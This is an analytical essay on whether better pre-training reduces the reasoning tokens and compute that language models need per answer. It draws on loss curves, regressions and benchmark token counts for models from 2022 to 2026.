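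Better decoding can reduce the compute that looped models use per token. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Zhang (2026) compares the model's prediction after the last loop with its prediction after an earlier one, and favours tokens that became more likely with the extra loops. Models using this method matched or beat their original accuracy with half as many loops, which cut the compute per token by 22.5% to 48.2%. Such methods can save compute without changing the number of tokens, so token counts can leave out savings as well as costs.

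Press reports have described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, but there is little public evidence. *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a company's online guide, quotes Pachocki's reply that the reporting was confused and that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, "including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4". That limits how many sequential operations Astra can do per token, but it does not settle whether some of its layers repeat. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, guesses from the same reply that Astra has three to four loops. If Astra does loop, a drop in its tokens compared with earlier OpenAI models would not indicate how much compute it uses per answer.

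### The experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing checkpoints of one model that received the same post-training would isolate the effect of pre-training, and every token would take the same compute. Applying two kinds of post-training to each checkpoint would also show how much post-training contributes. The table gives invented token counts at equal accuracy.

| | Reward for correctness only | Reward with a length penalty |
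|---|---|---|
| Weaker base model | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Stronger base model | 8,000 | 4,000 |

Pre-training accounts for only part of the 60% drop in tokens between the first and last models, so comparing those two alone could overstate its effect. In the full table, the better base model cuts tokens by 20%, and the penalty cuts the remainder by 50%. In practice the two effects may not multiply this way, because penalties seem to shorten the reasoning of stronger models more. A thorough experiment would therefore train each base model with several penalty strengths, as Arora and Zanette did, and compare the fewest tokens each needs to reach a given accuracy.

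"The same post-training" could mean equal reinforcement-learning compute, but then the stronger model may be further along in its training, and the length of its reasoning may still be changing. It could also mean training every model until it stops improving, which takes more compute for some models than for others.

Shen and colleagues came closest to this design with their chess models and mathematics checkpoints, but they compared accuracy at equal reinforcement-learning compute rather than tokens at equal accuracy. In chess, the ranking of models by pre-training loss closely matched their ranking after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 that rose with more reinforcement learning. They plotted reasoning length for only two chess models, which differed in size.

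Their results also show why equal accuracy is hard to arrange. For ten pre-training runs of a 20-million-parameter chess model, they estimated the ceiling, meaning the score that unlimited reinforcement learning would reach. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and runs with lower loss had higher ceilings. A model with a ceiling of 12% cannot match one at 40% by reasoning longer in a single attempt, so a comparison at equal accuracy needs repeated attempts or easier problems.

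Two other studies each applied the same reinforcement learning to different base models. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active for each token, and one with a trillion, 63 billion of them active. The larger scored 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, and the smaller 72% after 5,200. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model until reinforcement learning brought no further gain. A checkpoint pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens of text went from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K. Both studies report the accuracy of their models, but neither compares how many tokens the models needed to reach the same score.

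Bansal and colleagues also found that loss may be too coarse a measure of a base model for this purpose. A version with 4 billion parameters started out better at MATH but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the 1-billion-parameter original. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the original's pre-training increased the gain much more. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise stresses coverage, the range of correct solutions that a base model can produce, and cites evidence that it matters in addition to loss. Two base models with equal loss could therefore need different numbers of tokens after identical post-training, so the experiment should also include pairs with the same loss but different training text.

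## Base-model prediction loss and capability, 2022 to 2026

Bansal and colleagues could give different base models the same reinforcement learning because they had trained the models themselves. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, and until recently they couldn't tell how good a product's base model was. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve in December. These figures reflect only pre-training, so comparing them with capability scores gives a rough idea of how much capability came from pre-training and how much from everything else.

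### OpenAI's measurements

Pachocki sees training better "compressors" as the key to understanding progress in AI. A language model can compress text because software can store a token in fewer bits when the model considers it more probable, so better prediction means smaller files. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase and kept that sample out of their training.

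GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's article. Recent models have losses below 0.8. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the loss.

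| Loss | Model or forecast | Typical probability of the true token | A million tokens of code, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 179 kilobytes |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 164 kilobytes |
| 0.76 | First groundbreaking mathematics | 47% | 137 kilobytes |
| 0.70 | Start of the range in OpenAI's forecast | 50% | 126 kilobytes |

These small reductions in loss add up across tokens. For a 100-token function, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the true text a probability about three million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

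OpenAI also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss. One likely reason is that much of the uncertainty in a text comes from its author's arbitrary choices, such as the name of a variable, which reasoning can't determine. On tasks with a right answer, however, more test-time tokens can make up for a worse loss, so the trade-off between training and test-time compute appears only when we compare loss with performance on such tasks.

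### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

The first line is misleading about the early years. It falls by less than 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, but loss fell by about that much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. After GPT-4 there was almost no progress until the end of 2025. The second line is based on a few models and less than ten months of data, so its slope is uncertain.

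The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have considered a simpler explanation for the sharp fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, loss fell so fast because OpenAI applied bigger training runs and two years of accumulated improvements within a few months. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know it is true. If it is right, the average fall over the whole period, roughly 0.06 a year (from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026), is a better guide to the underlying pace than either line.

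Steady growth in training compute would not produce such a break. Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute divides the reducible loss, the part above the floor E, by about 1.4. Starting from Chinchilla's training budget, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.07, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.035. Loss can fall faster and faster only if compute grows faster than before or the data and methods improve.

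Converting the fall in loss into an equivalent amount of compute requires the loss floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties of basing safety limits on loss. The next table applies the Chinchilla exponents to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 for three possible floors.

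| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 5 times |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 75 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted those exponents to a different kind of text, so the right-hand column is only illustrative. Still, it shows that the loss record alone can't yield an exchange rate, because the same fall of 0.15 could represent less than one order of magnitude of training compute or almost two.

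### Capability while loss stood still

OpenAI's products improved greatly in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their base models' loss hardly changed. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI had this better base model in early 2025 but kept releasing products with a loss close to GPT-4's. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

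Lorica's pairing of GPT-4o and o3 is the closest to a controlled comparison. The two models' capability scores differ by 22 points despite roughly equal loss. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens together can raise capability a great deal at the same level of pre-training. It doesn't separate the effects of the two, because o3 had more reinforcement learning and also used more tokens per answer.

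Epoch AI looked for the same shift across the industry. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models' scores. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on three measures: Epoch AI's general capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On these measures, reasoning models started higher and their scores rose two to three times as fast.

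The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Capability gains at constant prediction loss may have been smaller on other kinds of work.

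*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, attributes that year's acceleration to OpenAI. The slope of OpenAI's best scores roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, while the slope of Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The writer suspects that Anthropic's scores accelerated because it made the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, each company got one acceleration from post-training, and AI agents speeding up Anthropic's research had less to do with the timing of its acceleration than many people assume.

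Kaplan's figures are inconclusive because Anthropic's prediction loss has also been falling, which means its newer models had better pre-training too. Anthropic's curve is also hard to compare with OpenAI's, since companies use different tokenizers and test data.

The causes of capability gains are even harder to separate for 2026. The prediction loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2, but the company also kept improving its post-training. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model. No published comparison shows how much each contributed to the model's 98% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

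### Capability at a fixed loss

With only one company's products, there are too few models to separate the effect of loss from that of everything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight models instead, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov ran the base models of 19 reasoning models on the same text, measured their loss, and fitted

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

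The score is Epoch AI's capability index. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvement at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

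The remaining half, about 6.4 points a year, is associated with better prediction. Not all of it should be credited to pre-training, because companies that can afford a strong base model can usually afford more reinforcement learning too, and the coefficient on loss includes part of the effect of that spending. The release date captures everything else that changed over those 18 months, including better post-training, longer reasoning, training on the outputs of stronger models, and perhaps practice on the kinds of question that the benchmarks contain.

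The sample is also small, with nineteen models for three fitted constants, and the models' more than hundredfold range in size makes it easier to explain a high percentage of the variation. When Ivanov used only one company's models, the estimate sometimes changed a lot, although 52% stayed within the error bars. Ivanov also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the machine.

Loss is a sensible variable for such a fit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that transformers with the same loss performed alike on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training text. Kaplan also says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. However, experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that loss is not a complete measure of capability.

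Ivanov's regression implies that if developers stopped lowering base-model prediction loss and everything else went on as before, open-weight models would keep improving at about half their recent speed. Ivanov doubts that this estimate would hold for the leading closed models, particularly if post-training and test-time compute became the only ways to make progress. Developers would then put more effort into both, and the estimate would be too low. Larsen and colleagues, from the AI Futures Project, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn current base models into a superhuman AI researcher. However, returns to post-training might shrink without new base models. The regression can't test this, because every company in its data was improving both.

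The gain from GPT-4o to o3 suggests a faster rate than Ivanov's. The models appeared less than a year apart, and if their scores are on the same index, as the size of the scores suggests, the 22-point gain is about three times Ivanov's annual gain. But it includes the one-off jump from a conventional model to a reasoning model, while Ivanov's sample contained only reasoning models.

The regression does not account for how many tokens each model used. A model that scored 6.9 points higher than one from a year earlier with the same prediction loss may have had better post-training, or may have written longer answers.

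### Whether the fall in loss is real

Several critics have questioned whether OpenAI's chart measures what it appears to measure. Ord mainly objects that the test consists of code, and recent models have seen more code in training. If a company doubled the share of code in its training text and changed nothing else, the loss on code would fall, but the model's knowledge of history or medicine might not improve. Raschka, who takes the chart as proof that pre-training has not stalled, also mentions the amount of code in the training mix as a source of future gains.

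Ivanov checked this for open-weight models with nine datasets in three groups: web text, code and miscellaneous text. All the text dated from after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised it. The loss on one group correlated strongly with the loss on the others, and the choice of group hardly changed the result. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, except for OpenAI, which may have shifted its training text towards code more sharply than the open-weight developers did. We would need a loss curve on other kinds of text to find out.

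Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch of tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary and tends to divide text into fewer tokens. Loss is an average per token, so the same quality of prediction gives a higher loss when there are fewer tokens. For example, if a sample takes 3,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and the model's total negative log probability is 2,700, the loss is 0.90. With 5% fewer tokens and the same total, it is about 0.95. An uncorrected change of this size would hide two years of progress at METR's earlier rate.

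This could make the flat years look flatter than they were. But it can't easily explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in the opposite direction. Ivanov avoided the problem by normalising the loss so that it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

Mowshowitz also notes OpenAI's admission that it has little held-out data. Average loss is sensitive to rare, confident mistakes. If a model gives one true token in a thousand a probability of one in ten billion, that adds about 0.023 to the loss, as much as a year of progress at the earlier rate. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could still be very capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. They add that changing the training objective, for example by training a model to predict several tokens at once, could shift the loss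 without a matching change in ability.

Some of the noise cancels out because every model is scored on the same test. A leak of test code into the training data would not cancel out, but for memorisation alone to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, a model would have to predict about 16% of the test tokens perfectly. Subtler forms of overlap are harder to rule out. For example, if earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the test code, later models from the same family would predict it unusually well.

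Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubts. The objections weaken the precise ratio of seven more than the claim that OpenAI's pre-training has improved. Capability scores also rose in 2026, and Raschka finds it striking how well loss still tracks performance in practice.

### Better data and better methods

Besides a larger model, the main sources of lower loss are a better recipe for building and training models and better training text. Whether the model grew makes a large difference to the compute needed for an answer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared recipes and text by choosing one openly published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on combinations of the two at several scales, up to 10¹⁹ operations.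 The oldest recipe was GPT-2's design, and the oldest text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest recipe came from the open model OLMo 2, and the newest text came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

The losses of these models can't be compared because their training texts differed, so the models were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest scale, better data gave the same score with 12 times less compute, and better recipes with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could largely get either one without the other. Adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

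If the two gains multiply, they come to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of three a year for algorithmic progress. The small scale of the experiment may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, so they probably undervalue such changes. They think the main contribution of model research was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small runs can't measure.

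Data quality may matter less at large scale, because a large model has more capacity to spare for poor text than a small one does. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times. Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Their three-to-one ratio in favour of data is therefore a poor guide to what lowered OpenAI's loss in 2026.

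A developer can use these gains to reach a lower loss with a model of the same size, which would show up in OpenAI's chart, or to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which would not. The years when OpenAI's chart is flat may include a good deal of progress of the second kind. If methods improved by a factor of 1.9 a year, the company could have matched GPT-4's loss in late 2025 with about a sixth of the training compute. Under compute-optimal training, each generated token would then take about 40% as much compute, so the model could generate 2.5 times as many reasoning tokens for the same compute per answer.

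Patel and Han also state that leading models are now up to 100 times "overtrained" relative to the Chinchilla optimum, to save inference compute for customers and during reinforcement learning, which generates enormous numbers of tokens. If they mean the ratio of training tokens to parameters, that is 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20, similar to Llama 3 8B. A model trained at that ratio on 10 trillion tokens would have only 5 billion parameters, which is small for a leading model, so the top of their range implies far more training text, much of it probably synthetic or repeated. Patel and Han did not investigate how well synthetic data works, which they consider crucial to whether pre-training can keep improving.

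### Solving problems without reasoning

Version 1 of the claim, that a stronger base model solves more problems when it must answer at once, is closely connected to loss. During pre-training, a model has to predict every token immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. If a line of test code checks that a function adds 3, 5 and 9 correctly, the model can predict the "17" at the end only by recalling the sum or doing the addition in its layers. Training rewards any ability of this kind, so we should expect no-reasoning capability to grow as loss falls.

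*Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), a satirical AI-written summary of a forum post, reports that OpenAI has found that models with lower prediction loss are more capable without reasoning. The experiment by He and colleagues points the same way, since the largest of their four open models solved the most problems without its reasoning. Neither result shows that lower loss causes the gain, because extra layers or loops could produce the same gain without better training.

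Version 1 gives little information about how many tokens harder problems need. Suppose a weaker model answers 20% of a set of problems immediately, needs 500 tokens each for another 10%, and needs 5,000 each for the remaining 70%. It averages 3,550 tokens per problem. A stronger model that answers the middle group immediately, but is otherwise the same, averages 3,500, a saving of about 1%. If the stronger model also combines enough steps to shorten the long answers by a fifth, the average falls to 2,800, a saving of 21%. The gain on a test without reasoning would be the same in both cases.

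## Scores against tokens in released models

Ivanov's regression left out the number of tokens, but testers of released models often record it and plot each model's score against the tokens or money it used per task. A model can score higher on such a chart because its developer improved it or because it wrote more, so we have to separate these causes before asking what effect better pre-training had.

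### Reading the curve

Testing a model at several effort settings gives points that form a curve. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the tokens by the same factor. On a straight rising line, if going from 40% to 50% takes ten times the tokens, going from 50% to 60% takes another tenfold increase. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord calls this kind of growth characteristic of brute force. Repeated sampling by Brown and colleagues produced similar lines between about 20% and 80%, so the shape of o1's curve doesn't show whether o1 did better than repeated sampling.

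Suppose an older model scores 40% with 1,000 tokens per question, 50% with 10,000 and 60% with 100,000. A user who raises the effort setting moves along this curve, and the model stays the same. A newer model that scores 50% with 1,000 tokens and 60% with 10,000 has a better curve. It scores ten points higher with the same tokens, and it needs a tenth of the tokens for the same score. Version 2 of the claim concerns the saving in tokens, which follows from the gap in scores:

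token saving in orders of magnitude = score gap at equal tokens / points gained per tenfold increase in tokens

This conversion becomes unreliable where the curve is nearly flat. If the older model gains only one point per tenfold increase in tokens, a one-point lead for a newer model converts to a tenfold saving in tokens. A little noise in the scores then looks like a huge change in efficiency.

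When a newer model scores higher with fewer tokens, its curve must have moved, unless the older model's extra tokens were lowering its score. When it scores higher with more tokens, we can't tell whether the curve moved until someone tests the older model with the larger budget. OpenAI's first results for o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, had this problem. The cheaper version of o3 used more than ten times as much inference compute as the comparable version of o1. The expensive version used more than a thousand times as much, or about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for the test. The released o1 and its preview versions overlap in cost, and in that range Ord sees a shift of about a factor of three.

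Ord expected the cost of o3's best result to take about five years to fall a thousandfold, assuming that better algorithms and cheaper chips cut costs about fourfold a year. MIRI later estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index falls about 73-fold a year, though the estimate varies greatly with the method. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take less than two years. Costs can also fall because of lower prices or smaller models, without any reduction in tokens.

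Evaluators have become wary of single scores for the same reason. METR (2026) considers a score at one fixed budget good enough for most purposes if scores level off early, but less useful if they are still rising at high spending. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposed reporting whole curves instead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a plateau in a curve can come from a limit on turns or time rather than from the model.

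The clearest evidence that newer models have different curves comes from *More compute, more capability*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested successive models at low to very high token budgets. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. One recent model could do hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, with an 80% success rate, when it had 2.5 million tokens, and four-hour tasks when it had 50 million. If newer models have steeper curves, their token saving over older models grows with the difficulty of the task, so a single figure can't describe it.

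AISI also found something like a minimum number of tokens for solving a task. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed rose from thousands for tasks that would take a skilled person a minute to millions for tasks that would take an hour. This resembles the theoretical result that some problems need more written steps as they get larger, although human time is a rough measure of difficulty and the minimum may fall as models improve. Newer models solved some tasks with fewer tokens, but did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

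### What reasoning added to the same base model

Moving from conventional to reasoning models can shift the curve of scores against tokens a long way with little or no additional pre-training. Epoch AI measured the improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have had to increase pre-training compute to get the same score without reasoning. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's conventional models, then used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score. By this estimate, o1 at high effort scored as well on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the pre-training compute. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to GPT-4o's training compute.

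The fit probably underestimates the gain. OpenAI's later conventional models had better algorithms as well as more compute, but the fit attributes their higher scores to compute alone, so it converts a given rise in score into too little compute. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI assumed were the same model before and after reasoning training, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times the compute depending on the benchmark, with a central value of about 10.

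These gains also came with far longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its extended reasoning off, and another 10 to 20 times as many with it on. Roughly 20 to 60 times the tokens, plus the reinforcement learning, therefore replaced about ten times the pre-training compute. A compute-optimal model with ten times the training compute would use 3.2 times as much compute per token. If its answers were as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, it would need 6 to 19 times less inference compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. That puts the exchange rate between 0.8 and 1.3, close to the estimates from Hex, but it leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

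Epoch AI attributed the gain about equally to reasoning training and to longer reasoning. Ord thought this gave training too much credit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with its reasoning off. He plotted the newer model's scores against its tokens at several settings, drew a line through them, and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the line. That distance is what the training added at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the improvement came from using more tokens.

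| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Most of the gain therefore requires extra tokens for every answer. Longer answers alone would not necessarily have produced it, because the conventional model had not learned to use so many tokens productively. Ord says that the training taught the model to reason at up to 30 times the length on MATH. His split is more useful for estimating the compute the improvement requires than for explaining what caused it.

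His figures also give a rough estimate of the tokens saved. On MATH, a gain of 28 points for 30 times the tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase, so a 6-point gap corresponds to about a twofold difference in tokens. If this trend holds at lower token counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with about half the tokens. If the two share a base model, as Ord and Epoch AI assume, none of this saving came from better pre-training.

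GPT-4.5 is the closest to the opposite experiment, a large increase in pre-training without reasoning. Ord puts its training compute at about ten times GPT-4's, and its loss was unusually low for its release date. Epoch AI notes that o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3-mini at medium and high effort all outperformed it on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. GPT-4.5's reputation for good writing might have suggested a better result.

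The comparison is evidence that reasoning can outweigh a large advantage in pre-training, even on a task where no program can check the answer. But one model gave short answers and the others gave long ones, so we can't tell from it how many tokens GPT-4.5 would have needed with the same reasoning training as o3-mini.

### Ten times the training for a fourteenth of the tokens

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, compared token use at equal scores. He estimated that models with ten times less training compute needed 14 times as many tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. He made the estimate alone, and it is not an official position of the institute. He sorted public test results from Artificial Analysis into bands by training compute and by tokens used. He then averaged the ten best scores in each band and found the number of tokens at which each training-compute group's line crossed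 70%.

The totals of 1.6 million and 111,300 tokens are for a whole run of the benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each run included every question once, the models with less training used about 8,100 tokens per question, which is typical of a reasoning model, and the others used about 560, which is typical of a conventional one. The comparison may therefore be partly between smaller models that reasoned at length and large models that hardly reasoned. If so, it measures how much reasoning compensates for less pre-training. That is a valid way to measure the trade-off, but it wouldn't show that a better base model shortens the reasoning of a model that already reasons.

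The ratio of training compute is uncertain too. Each band is half an order of magnitude wide, so two models from bands that start at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations can differ by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 32. The developers of most closed models haven't disclosed their training compute either, and the analysis relies on estimates. The break-even rule gives these results:

| Ratio of training compute | Fewer tokens needed to break even | Fewer tokens observed | Exchange rate | Best share for training |
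|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.8 times | 14 times | 1.8 | 65% |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 14 times | 0.7 | 40% |
| 32 | 5.6 times | 14 times | 0.3 | 21% |

The better-trained models exceed the break-even factor in every row, so they probably used less compute per answer on this benchmark. The best division of compute between training and test time is much less certain.

OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, are a cleaner pair to compare because they were released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. Both are mixtures of experts, and the larger has only 5.1 billion active parameters, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller. To use less compute at test time, it therefore has to cut tokens by a factor of only about 1.4, rather than the factor of 3 given by the square-root rule.

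MIRI reports that the larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget, so it needs fewer tokens to reach any score that both models achieve. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for extra reasoning to make up for its weakness. These gains are rough estimates based on only two effort settings per model, but the pattern fits AISI's finding that better models benefit more from large token budgets on hard tasks.

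These estimates matter for rules that set thresholds in training compute. MIRI's governance researchers have proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and oversight for runs above 10²², and ban post-training above 10²³. Ord had worried that a developer could use enough inference to make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The data suggest that a developer might gain one order of magnitude this way, but probably not three. Making up for one order of magnitude of training takes about 14 times the tokens, and scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every period analysed. However, using inference this way gets cheaper as prices fall, and the analysis doesn't cover repeated sampling or teams of agents. Ord also worried that a developer could use long, expensive answers from a permitted model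 as training text for its successor, improving the successor without crossing the threshold. This worry is harder to dismiss. The analysis finds that the conditions for such training exist, but public data can't show whether anyone does it.

### The models of 2026

OpenAI's releases provide the longest run of comparisons in which a newer model scores higher with fewer tokens. The scores and costs in the table come from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly with each model at its highest effort setting. Each row compares two models on the same version of the index.

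| Newer model (older model) | Change in score | Output tokens | Price per token | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4), April | +3 | About 40% fewer | About double | About 20% higher |
| GPT-6 Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol), September | +6 | Fewer | 2.5 times | About 60% higher |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (GPT-6 Sol), September | +4 | 10% to 30% more | Same, with cheaper cached input | 31% lower |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (GPT-6 Astra), November | +5 | Fewer | 20% lower | Not reported |
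| GPT-6.2 Sol (GPT-6.1 Sol), November | +2 | Fewer | Same | Not reported |

GPT-5.5 is the best documented case. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it uses 40% fewer tokens at double the price per token, so it costs 20% more to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored higher than GPT-5.4 on three programming tests while using fewer tokens, including a rise from 75.1% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The curve of score against tokens must therefore have moved, and the base model did improve between the two releases. Whether each answer also takes less compute is unclear. If the doubled price reflected double the compute per token, the number of tokens would have had to fall by more than half for each answer to take less compute. OpenAI notes that larger models are often slower to run, but that it matched GPT-5.4's speed per token by redesigning how it serves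 GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is larger. The higher score also complicates the comparison, because GPT-5.5 could match GPT-5.4's score at a lower effort setting and use still fewer tokens.

GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points in September. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, at a cost of $3.26, and Fable used 78,000, at $7.63. Fable used almost three times as many tokens for the same score, but the two companies may train their models in entirely different ways.

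Output tokens account for only about 40% of Astra's $3.26 cost per task, since 27,000 tokens at $50 per million cost $1.35. Most of the rest is presumably the cost of input, because an agent that works in many turns keeps rereading its instructions, files and earlier steps. A model that takes fewer turns spends less on both input and output.

But fewer turns can also mean less thorough work. On GDPval-AA, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task to GPT-5.6 Sol's 45, and its rating was about 45 points lower. On computer-use tasks, however, OpenAI reports that Astra scored higher in less time, with 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

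In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's price list alone could account for the difference. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's did, and cached input, which is text the model has already processed, costs a tenth as much. If the two models used exactly the same tokens, Sol's bill would therefore be between 10% and 20% of Astra's. The result shows that a cheaper model now does the same work, but not whether it needs fewer tokens. The lower price may reflect a smaller model, better chips or a smaller profit margin.

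OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both models give better results with fewer output tokens. When they were released, every model on the frontier of score against output tokens was OpenAI's except Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest score of any model. But on the firm's coding index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points. Most of Sol's loss came from a test of questions about code, on which it left out key facts more often than its predecessor.

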